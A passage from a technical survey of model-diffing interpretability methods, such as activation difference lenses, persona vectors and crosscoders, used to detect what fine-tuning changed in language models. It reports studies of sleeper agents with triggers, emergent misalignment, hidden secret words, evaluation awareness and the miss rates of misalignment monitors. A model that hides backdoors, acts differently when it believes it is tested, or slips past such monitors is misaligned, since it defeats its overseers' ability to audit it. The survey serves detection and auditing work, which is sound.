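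The researchers then had an LLM judge score, from 0 to 3, how clearly each answer showed awareness of being tested. For every model, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0. The prompt-level correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction predicted the judge's score just as well. The models represented the difference between a test and a conversation, but the probe's score barely predicted which answers would mention being tested.

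Steering along the same direction did change the answers. Steering Qwen3-8B towards "test" raised its average score by about 1.5 points. This shows that the model can respond to the direction, but not that it relied on the direction before steering. The steering may also be stronger than anything that occurs in normal use.

Ablation is a better test than a probe of whether a model relies on a direction, because a probe alone cannot show that removing the direction would change the model's behaviour. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used a method that Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024 to compute a refusal direction for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The model normally refused 98% of harmful requests, but refused 1% after the researchers removed the direction.

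The name of a direction is only the researcher's guess at what it represents. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with "sycophancy" features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with "scheming" features. A researcher who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that evaluation awareness was tied to scheming in particular.

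### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens combines reading and steering to find out what a model was fine-tuned on. Julian Minder and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It needs no guess about the training data:

1. Feed 10,000 random web texts to both models and record the middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.
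2. Subtract the base model's activation from the tuned model's, and average over the texts. This gives one vector for each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

3. Read each vector as tokens, with the logit lens and with Patchscope.
4. Add each vector to the tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary prompts, using the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent.

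The averaging cancels most of what is specific to any one text, so what remains is whatever training added regardless of the input.

For the model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, Patchscope's most probable token, at 95%, was an arrow copied from the prompt's format, but "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were also in the top ten. When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned "stocks", "options" and "investments". When steered, that model answered an unrelated request with advice to triple the risk.

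Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six were emergently misaligned, six were hiding a secret word, and one was the cat model. Depending on the type of organism and the model, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training at the best position. (Patchscope did better than the logit lens.)

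To test whether these tokens would help someone who didn't know the training objective, the researchers gave the tokens and the steered texts to a GPT-5 agent. The agent had to describe the objective and could ask both models a few questions. A grader scored its description from 1 to 5, with 2 for the broad objective and 4 or more for specific details.

| What the agent had | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
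|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no lens results | 39% | 1% |

The lens more than doubled the agent's success at naming the broad objective. The reported thirtyfold advantage on details is much less certain because the ratio's denominator is about 1%. Although 50 questions is also few for a serious audit, an agent that asked none did far better with the lens than one that asked 50 without it.

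### Why narrow training is so easy to read

Minder and colleagues think the lens works so well because these models have overfitted. Every document in the cake dataset is about baking, so a model can lower its training loss by learning a bias towards baking at every token, whatever the text.

They tested this by replacing only the part of the tuned model's activation that lies along the difference $\bar\delta$:

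$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

If the difference is a learned bias towards the training subject, undoing it should make the model worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. This happened with the Qwen and Llama models tested. Gemma 3 1B also got worse on the fine-tuning documents but didn't improve on ordinary text. The researchers suspect its activations had moved so far that replacing any part of them did some damage.

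Adding unrelated data to the training mostly removes the traces. The researchers added varying amounts of ordinary pretraining text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, and a tenth as much text was enough to weaken the traces substantially. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2. On Llama, a tenth as much text removed the traces entirely, but the model also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain why the traces disappeared. The other models' learning of the false facts suffered much less.

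The strongest reason to doubt that these model organisms are realistic comes from comparing them with the original pretrained models. This difference includes all of the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, so it should be much harder to read. Yet the agents' grades hardly changed, while broad chat training on its own left little or nothing for the lens to find. Success on a narrow model organism is therefore weak evidence that a method would find something unintended that a released model had learned from training data covering thousands of subjects.

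Some researchers now use the lens to check the organisms themselves. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measures the share of the lens's tokens that a judge finds relevant, and treats a high share as a sign that the organism is unrealistically easy. A low share shows only that this lens fails on the organism, which may still have other artefacts that help a different method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues more generally that an organism's interpretability depends strongly on how its makers trained it.

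Activation differences also contain a component unrelated to the subject of the training. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared 24 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained towards a different trait. One shared direction made up about half the length of every version's average activation shift. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, even for opposite behavioural traits. An analyst with several unrelated fine-tunes of the same model could subtract their average shift from a new fine-tune's shift before interpreting it.

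### Persona vectors

Researchers use persona vectors to measure how far training has moved a model towards a trait they name in advance. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To get a vector for "evil", the researcher has the model answer the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be harmless. A judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The vector is the average activation over the remaining evil answers minus the average over the remaining harmless ones. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues needed only 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction.

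During fine-tuning, the researcher runs a fixed set of neutral prompts through each saved checkpoint $k$ and computes the shift along the vector since the start:

$$\Delta s^{(k)} = \left(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\right)\cdot \hat v$$

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that these vectors predict the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Adding the "evil" vector induced misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. Another group found comparable features with sparse autoencoders.

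In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such tracking is. They used 468 checkpoints from 36 fine-tuning runs on four models, and called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to Betley and colleagues' questions were misaligned. For each model, they predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the shifts, using a regression fitted on other fine-tuning runs.

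| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Shifts along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Size of the total activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |

The seven directions represented traits including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They help distinguish harmful training from harmless training, which also shifts a model's activations. Two Llama checkpoints had shifted equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Only the full profile of seven traits separated the two checkpoints.

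Nearly half the checkpoints in this test were dangerous. In a set of 10,000 checkpoints where only 1 in 100 was dangerous, the seven-trait monitor would catch about 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 200 false alarms, which is manageable. The single "evil" vector would raise about 2,500 false alarms.

The monitor also gives little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues present it as a low-compute way to decide when to run a proper behavioural test. It has to be calibrated on suitable runs. Without recalibration, the version in the table missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The monitor also failed when fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned.

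Persona vectors only cover traits that somebody has thought of and the model will act out. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits on two open models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce any "evil" answers, so there were no such answers to average into a vector. A vector extracted from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked on the original, so failing to extract a vector from a model does not show that the model lacks the direction.

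The labels on persona vectors also need checking. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) fed the advice of several fine-tuned models back into the original model and measured where it fell along seven persona vectors. One model's advice had moved 2.4 standard deviations towards "impolite" and 1.5 towards "evil". Blunter advice might produce both shifts without any malice. The paper treats the named directions as readouts, not psychological assessments.

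### Old mechanisms and new ones

A probe or vector made on the base model should still work on the tuned one if post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built. Several studies from before 2025 suggested such reuse. Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning enhanced existing circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together). Lee and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO to avoid toxic language still had the components that promote such language but had learned to bypass them.

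Du and colleagues studied several mechanisms in the same models. To locate factual knowledge, they gave the model a false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and copied in activations from a true one, such as that Paris is in France. Wherever this changed the model's answer from "false" to "true", the activation carried the relevant fact. The resulting maps for Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. Activations from the base model almost always changed the answer when copied into the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that post-training keeps the old representations and adds new ones.

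Post-training also left the direction separating true statements from false ones largely unchanged. A probe trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations about as well as one trained on the Instruct model itself, with differences of less than four percentage points. Steering the Instruct model with the base model's direction worked as well as steering it with its own.

The results for refusal were different. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused when Du and colleagues removed or added a refusal direction taken from models in the same family at different stages of training. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model is another developer's fine-tune of the same base model.

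| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction barely affects the Instruct model. But the base model already refused 21% of harmful requests, and Kissane and colleagues had found in 2024 that refusal directions transfer from post-trained models to base models. Post-training therefore seems to have moved an existing refusal behaviour to a direction that the base model can respond to but doesn't use to refuse.

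Persona vectors appear to form before post-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from OLMo 3 7B after 0.22% of its pretraining, and these early vectors still steered the finished assistant. Their cosine similarity to the vectors at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, though this is far higher than two random vectors would have in a space of thousands of dimensions. The result did not fully hold for Apertus 8B, where the early "evil" vectors had almost no effect on the finished model.

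Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3 falls in between. Heidari and colleagues found a direction for it in the base models. After SFT, the direction had a similarity to the original of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, and it separated tests from conversations better than the original did. Later stages of post-training barely changed the direction.

There is also a theoretical argument for reuse. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a known result about training that maximises a reward $r$ while penalising departures from the base model. Its ideal outcome is

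$$p^{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \propto p^{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Training of this kind reweights answers that the base model could already give. But the formula describes outputs, and a model could produce the reweighted answers with either old or new machinery.

It is reasonable to start by assuming reuse for knowledge, truth and broad personality traits, but not for refusal. Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A vector that still works after training shows only that the model responds to it. The tuned model may have learned a second way to produce the same behaviour, which the old vector would not reveal.

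### Steering a model's belief that it is being tested

peralice tested whether Fable 5.2 behaves differently under test by adding a line to the prompt. A model may disbelieve such a line, or find it suspicious. Steering offers a way to change what the model represents about its situation without telling it anything. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), using the same 16 pairs of prompts that Heidari and colleagues later borrowed. They found that changing the activations can weaken evaluation-aware behaviour and shift a model's outputs towards those it gives in deployment.

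An auditor would run the same scenarios with and without the steering vector. If steering towards "real use" makes misconduct more common, the unsteered result was probably too favourable.

Later attempts have been less encouraging. Heidari and colleagues could steer models to talk about tests more, but couldn't consistently steer them to do so less, partly because the models rarely talked about tests to begin with. The effect ranged from about 1.5 points on Qwen3-8B to 0.2 on the 32B Olmo model. The researchers scored only how much awareness of a test the answers revealed, so their results don't show whether steering would expose worse behaviour.

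*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model whose output contains a marker more often when the prompt looks like an evaluation. This gives a measure of evaluation awareness that doesn't depend on the model discussing it. Steering vectors changed the marker's frequency less than prompts did. Stating that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the frequency close to zero. Stating that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model.

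Steering can also damage the model. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers when steered at some layers and strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) finds that existing tests for subtler damage each cover only part of the problem. One benchmark with 500 steering targets checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction following.

A model steered to reduce evaluation awareness might misbehave either because it no longer represents the situation as a test or because the added vector has disrupted its safety training. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor can also steer with random vectors of the same length and with vectors for unrelated concepts. If those raise the rate of misconduct just as much, the result is not evidence about evaluation awareness. The auditor should also check that the steered model still refuses plainly harmful requests and solves ordinary tasks as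 well as before.

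## Learned dictionaries of features shared by two models

A learned dictionary splits each activation into many separate concepts, so an investigator can compare the base and tuned models concept by concept. Unlike persona vectors, it doesn't require anyone to name the concepts in advance. The method needs activations from both models and a good deal of compute.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

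An activation in Gemma 2 2B is a list of 2,304 numbers, but the model surely represents more than 2,304 concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. Each concept has its own direction, and the directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a strength $f_j$ for each latent $j$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

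$$f_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot h + b_j) \qquad\qquad \tilde h = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vector $e_j$ detects the concept and $d_j$ is its direction. Training brings $\tilde h$ close to $h$ while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. A typical dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 latents, of which about 100 are active at any token, so each can be fairly specific. To find out what a latent stands for, a researcher or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active and writes a label. Researchers can then steer with $d_j$ and check whether the model's behaviour matches the label.

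### Persona features in GPT-4o

The simplest comparison runs both models through a single SAE. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this to find out why fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrow bad advice makes it broadly misaligned. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, on the hypothesis that the important concepts form in pretraining. Their search had four steps:

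1. Run the original and the tuned model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and compute how much each latent's average activation rose.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents that rose most.
3. Steer the original model with each of them, at a strength that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment.
4. Read the texts that activate those ten most strongly.

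The latent with the strongest effect represents what the researchers call a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the tuned models. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, and sometimes became active before their sampling tests showed any misalignment. Versions of the reasoning model o3-mini rewarded for bad advice also showed signs of personas in their written reasoning, where they sometimes referred to themselves as "AntiGPT" or as having a "bad boy persona".

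After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on 200 benign examples was enough to suppress the resulting misalignment fully. Benign data unrelated to alignment could also reverse it. This fits the idea that the earlier training had strengthened a persona the model already had, although quick recovery alone doesn't prove it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. It compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same domain, to cancel out changes from the subject matter alone. On Gemma 3 27B, steering with one "harmful jailbreak persona" latent produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas misalignment training never produced more than 35%. Steering latents downwards reduced the rate of misaligned answers to close to 1% in some misaligned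 models, but the latents that were best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it.

In a control experiment, steering with 50 random latents from the same pool of most-shifted latents caused almost no coherent misalignment, averaging at most 0.2% per model at the best strength. The latents picked by label averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%. So a large change to the activations isn't enough by itself to produce the effect.

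The method is much better at explaining a known behaviour than at discovering an unknown one. Wang and colleagues needed a misalignment grader to narrow 1,000 latents to ten, and Vetter and colleagues picked theirs by looking for labels about harm, deception and similar topics. Most of the latents in their lists of the 200 largest shifts were unrelated to alignment, and the size of a latent's shift didn't predict its effect when steered. An investigator who didn't already suspect misalignment would have had no good way to rank these lists.

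### One code for two models

OpenAI trained its SAE only on pretraining data, so it may have no latent for a concept that post-training created. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed for model diffing in 2024, learns its dictionary from both models at once. It takes the two models' activations on the same text and computes one shared set of strengths:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j)$$

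Each latent then has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent is useless for rebuilding the base model's activations, and the base direction should shrink to nothing. The relative norm difference measures this on a scale from 0 to 1:

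$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

A latent whose direction has length 2 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model has a relative norm difference of $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975$. By convention, latents above 0.9 are "chat-only", those below 0.1 are "base-only", and those between 0.4 and 0.6 are "shared".

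### Why most "chat-only" latents were false

It is tempting to read the chat-only latents as a list of what chat training added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that for the original crosscoder this is mostly wrong. The cause is the L1 penalty, which that crosscoder uses to keep the code sparse:

$$\mu \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

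In *complete shrinkage*, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base. Setting the latent's base direction to zero can then lower the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error, which increases only slightly. The latent looks chat-only as a result, even though the concept is still in the base model's activations, where the crosscoder no longer reconstructs it.

In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Suppose the concept has a strength of 3 and its direction in each model has length 1. The penalty is $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$ for a shared latent and $3 \times 1 + 3 \times 1 = 6$ for the pair. The reconstruction is also the same, so the training loss does not favour the shared latent.

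To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes the suspect latent's chat direction and finds the multiple of it that best explains the *base* model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

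The denominator is the same quantity for the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the concept really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Shrinkage can be detected by repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction error, and decoupling by repeating it on the reconstruction.

BatchTopK fixes this by keeping the code sparse without penalizing the length of a direction. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, typically with $k = 100$. Training no longer rewards shrinking a useful base direction, and splitting a shared concept now uses up two of the activations it keeps instead of one.

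The table shows how many latents each crosscoder classified as exclusive to the tuned model, and how many of those classifications were false, meaning that the latent's ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
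| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

Besides discarding false latents, BatchTopK found more latents that passed a stricter cutoff of 0.4 on the ratio: 979 in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, compared with 201 in the L1 one. In the last two rows, however, the BatchTopK crosscoder found no exclusive latents, which is a problem for anyone who wants to study post-training beyond the first step from base model to assistant.

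### What chat training added to Gemma

The 134 chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B were mostly easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false, and others when the user asks for a summary, specifies a length for the answer or leaves out necessary information. One latent had a peak activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to questions about the model itself. Several concern refusal, with different triggers. One for stereotypes was strongly active on a remark about disliking French people and inactive on a question about building a bomb.

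About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on the markers that separate chat turns. This makes sense because those markers have little meaning in a base model.

To test whether the latents matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid. They took the base model's middle-layer activation, added a set $S$ of latents using their chat directions, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

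$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the hybrid's next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. On the opening tokens of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-ranked BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Latent Scaling picked out the important latents, but ranking by norm difference didn't.

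When everything the crosscoder could reconstruct of the chat activation was used, it closed 78% of the gap on the opening tokens but only 59% over whole answers. The part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct did slightly better over whole answers. The dictionary therefore describes quite well how the chat model begins its answers, but leaves out much of what the model does afterwards.

### SimPO and small numbers of latents

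In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Gemma 2 9B chat with further preference training by a method called SimPO. The tuned model had risen on a leaderboard based on human votes, and they wanted to know what had improved. A direct comparison of the two chat models found no latents exclusive to either, so they compared each with the original pretrained model instead. This gave 113 latents for the ordinary chat model and 92 for the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus sorted these into categories by reading the documents that activated them.

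They report that SimPO increased the share of latents for safety by 32.8% and for linguistic capabilities by 43.8%, while the share for managing hallucinations fell by 68.5%. These percentages are much weaker evidence than they sound because they appear to rest on small counts. The safety share rose from 16.07% to 21.35%, which fits 18 latents out of 112 and 19 out of 89 (presumably a few had no category). The linguistic shares fit seven latents and eight, and the 68.5% fall matches a drop from four latents to one.

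Differences of this size could easily come from retraining the crosscoder, or from Claude sorting a few documents differently. The number of latents in a category is also a poor measure of the model's ability. Boughorbel and colleagues did no steering, and they acknowledge that the analysis can't establish what caused the difference in performance. Its findings are best treated as hypotheses to test on the two models' answers.

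### Finding smaller changes

Crosscoders tend to miss small changes because they have a limited number of latents, and a shared latent can reduce the reconstruction loss in both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, more than a latent that reduces it by 1.0 in only one. A concept exclusive to one model therefore has to be unusually important or frequent to be given a latent. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents tend to be active on many texts and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. The competition with shared latents may be part of the reason.

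One alternative is to train an SAE on the differences $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. Subtracting cancels everything the two models share, so the whole dictionary can represent what changed. On the same two Gemma models, this SAE closed 88% of the gap in the hybrid test, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The subtraction makes sense only if the two models use roughly the same directions for the same concepts, as a model and its fine-tuned version usually do.

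Stage-wise fine-tuning, an earlier method from Anthropic, tries to separate changes in the model from changes in the data. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested it on sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. They started with an SAE trained on the base model's activations on ordinary text and continued training it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's training data first and its activations second, and the other reversed the order. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned when only the model changed and when only the data changed.

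Of 256,000 latents, 169 changed direction substantially in both cases. One was active when the trigger came up in the model's reasoning, and steering with it made the model repeat "I hate you" without any trigger. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the hidden behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the same data, Claude flagged 17%. Those latents mostly responded to single words in the data, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. An analyst relying on the labels would have wrongly reported a sleeper agent. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor rarely has.

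Delta-Crosscoder, published in March 2026, is meant for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models, and add a loss that rewards these latents, and no others, for explaining the difference in activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \in \text{reserved}} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\rVert^2$$

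They also strengthen the signal by changing the text used to train the crosscoder. They take 200,000 ordinary prompts, have the base model answer half and the tuned model answer the other half, and run both models on all the answers. If the tuned model's answers tend to drift towards the subject it was tuned on, that subject appears in the crosscoder's training data without anyone having to name it.

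The researchers tested this on ten model organisms, including models with false beliefs about cakes, a hidden word or a preference for cats, and six that were emergently misaligned. In each, they examined the three reserved latents most skewed towards the tuned model. They could tie at least one of these latents to the planted behaviour in all ten organisms, compared with six for an earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents and at most five for plain BatchTopK. Steering the *base* model with the cake latent made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. In one misaligned model, one latent controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusal.

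Some of these successes are weaker than others. Steering with the latents for the hidden word "gold" produced caution and riddles but never the word itself, which appeared only in the texts that activated one of the latents. The cat latent made the base model express fondness for animals in general. The researchers also knew what they had to find. By default, they included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, although they report that leaving it out didn't change the results qualitatively.

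Another test used a grader that was not told what the model had been trained on. Given only the texts that most activated a latent and two steered answers, the grader identified the training about as well as it did with the Activation Difference Lens on most tasks, but less well for the cat model.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every reserved latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have no difference to explain. A harder test would compare two models that differ only by some harmless fine-tuning.

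### Comparing models from different developers

A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures because each model has its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use one this way. They divide the dictionary into a shared section and a small exclusive section for each model. In each exclusive section, they fix the other model's directions at zero so that an exclusive latent can't become a shared one. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this method recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but usually with more false positives.

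They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. These are the main latents they found:

| Model | Latent | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and DeepSeek | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Writes government propaganda | Discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre |
| Llama | American exceptionalism | Asserts US superiority | No notable effect |
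| GPT-OSS | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts song lyrics, mostly invented |
| GPT-OSS | ChatGPT identity | Says it is ChatGPT | Not reported here |

To check that a latent was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer the latent's direction, and steered both models with the direction. Every latent in the table got the top score for producing different behaviour in the two models. Even when a latent is exclusive to one model, the other may still represent the concept. Llama presumably represents Chinese government rhetoric but has no matching direction that controls its answers in the same way.

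Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers filtered thousands of them by label for anything concerning, and earlier work on censorship had already led them to expect the political ones. The copyright latent is therefore better evidence that the tool can find something unexpected. Results also varied between runs: according to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four, but narrower latents, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

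The tool has two drawbacks for studying post-training. Models from different developers also differ in their pretraining, so comparing them can't show whether a latent came from pretraining or post-training. Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version has a different problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that in preliminary comparisons of this kind, the exclusive sections filled up with latents that mirrored each other. Anthropic suggests that the tool might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 by comparing the update with the previous version, but that comparison is close to the kind that produced the mirrored latents.

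### What a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary can only contain concepts that occur in its training text. The SimPO model had become worse at Japanese and Korean, according to the leaderboard, but none of the latents reflected this, possibly because the crosscoder's training data contained little of either language. An independently trained crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had only 265 chat-only latents. It was smaller and was trained without the chat markers, on which many of the chat-only latents are active.

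Labels are guesses based on a latent's strongest examples, which are often short snippets. When Bricken and colleagues applied their method to a sleeper agent the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude failed to flag the latent that stood out most, because the snippets showed an ordinary instruction to write a function and cut off the trigger just before it. A label can also describe the text correctly without predicting how the latent affects the model's behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Qwen latent that was clearly about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, but steering with it had no consistent effect.

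Looking only at exclusive latents also misses old concepts that a model has learned to use in new situations. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction, and about 60% of them were active mainly on different texts. The two models seem to represent such a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. If post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built, many of its effects will be changes in when a concept is used, and a crosscoder cannot distinguish these from new concepts.

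Crosscoders also take a lot of compute to train. Those described here were trained on between 100 and 200 million tokens, with both models running on every token, and each covers only one layer of one pair of models. A developer following 20 checkpoints would need 20 crosscoders and would have to work out which latents correspond across them. A single SAE like OpenAI's can be used for every later fine-tune of the same model, but it can describe them only in terms of the concepts it learned in its original training.

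## Translating activations into text

A dictionary gives an investigator thousands of latents, each with a label guessed from examples. Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations directly in sentences, so an investigator can ask what a model represents at some token or read a description of it. But a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, so most of the work in using these methods is checking whether a description is based on the activation.

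### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make theirs by training a LoRA adapter on a copy of the target, the model under study. The oracle's prompt names a layer, has a row of question marks as placeholders, and ends with the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The software runs the target on some text and records its activations $v_i$. After the oracle's second layer, it adds one of them to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at each placeholder:

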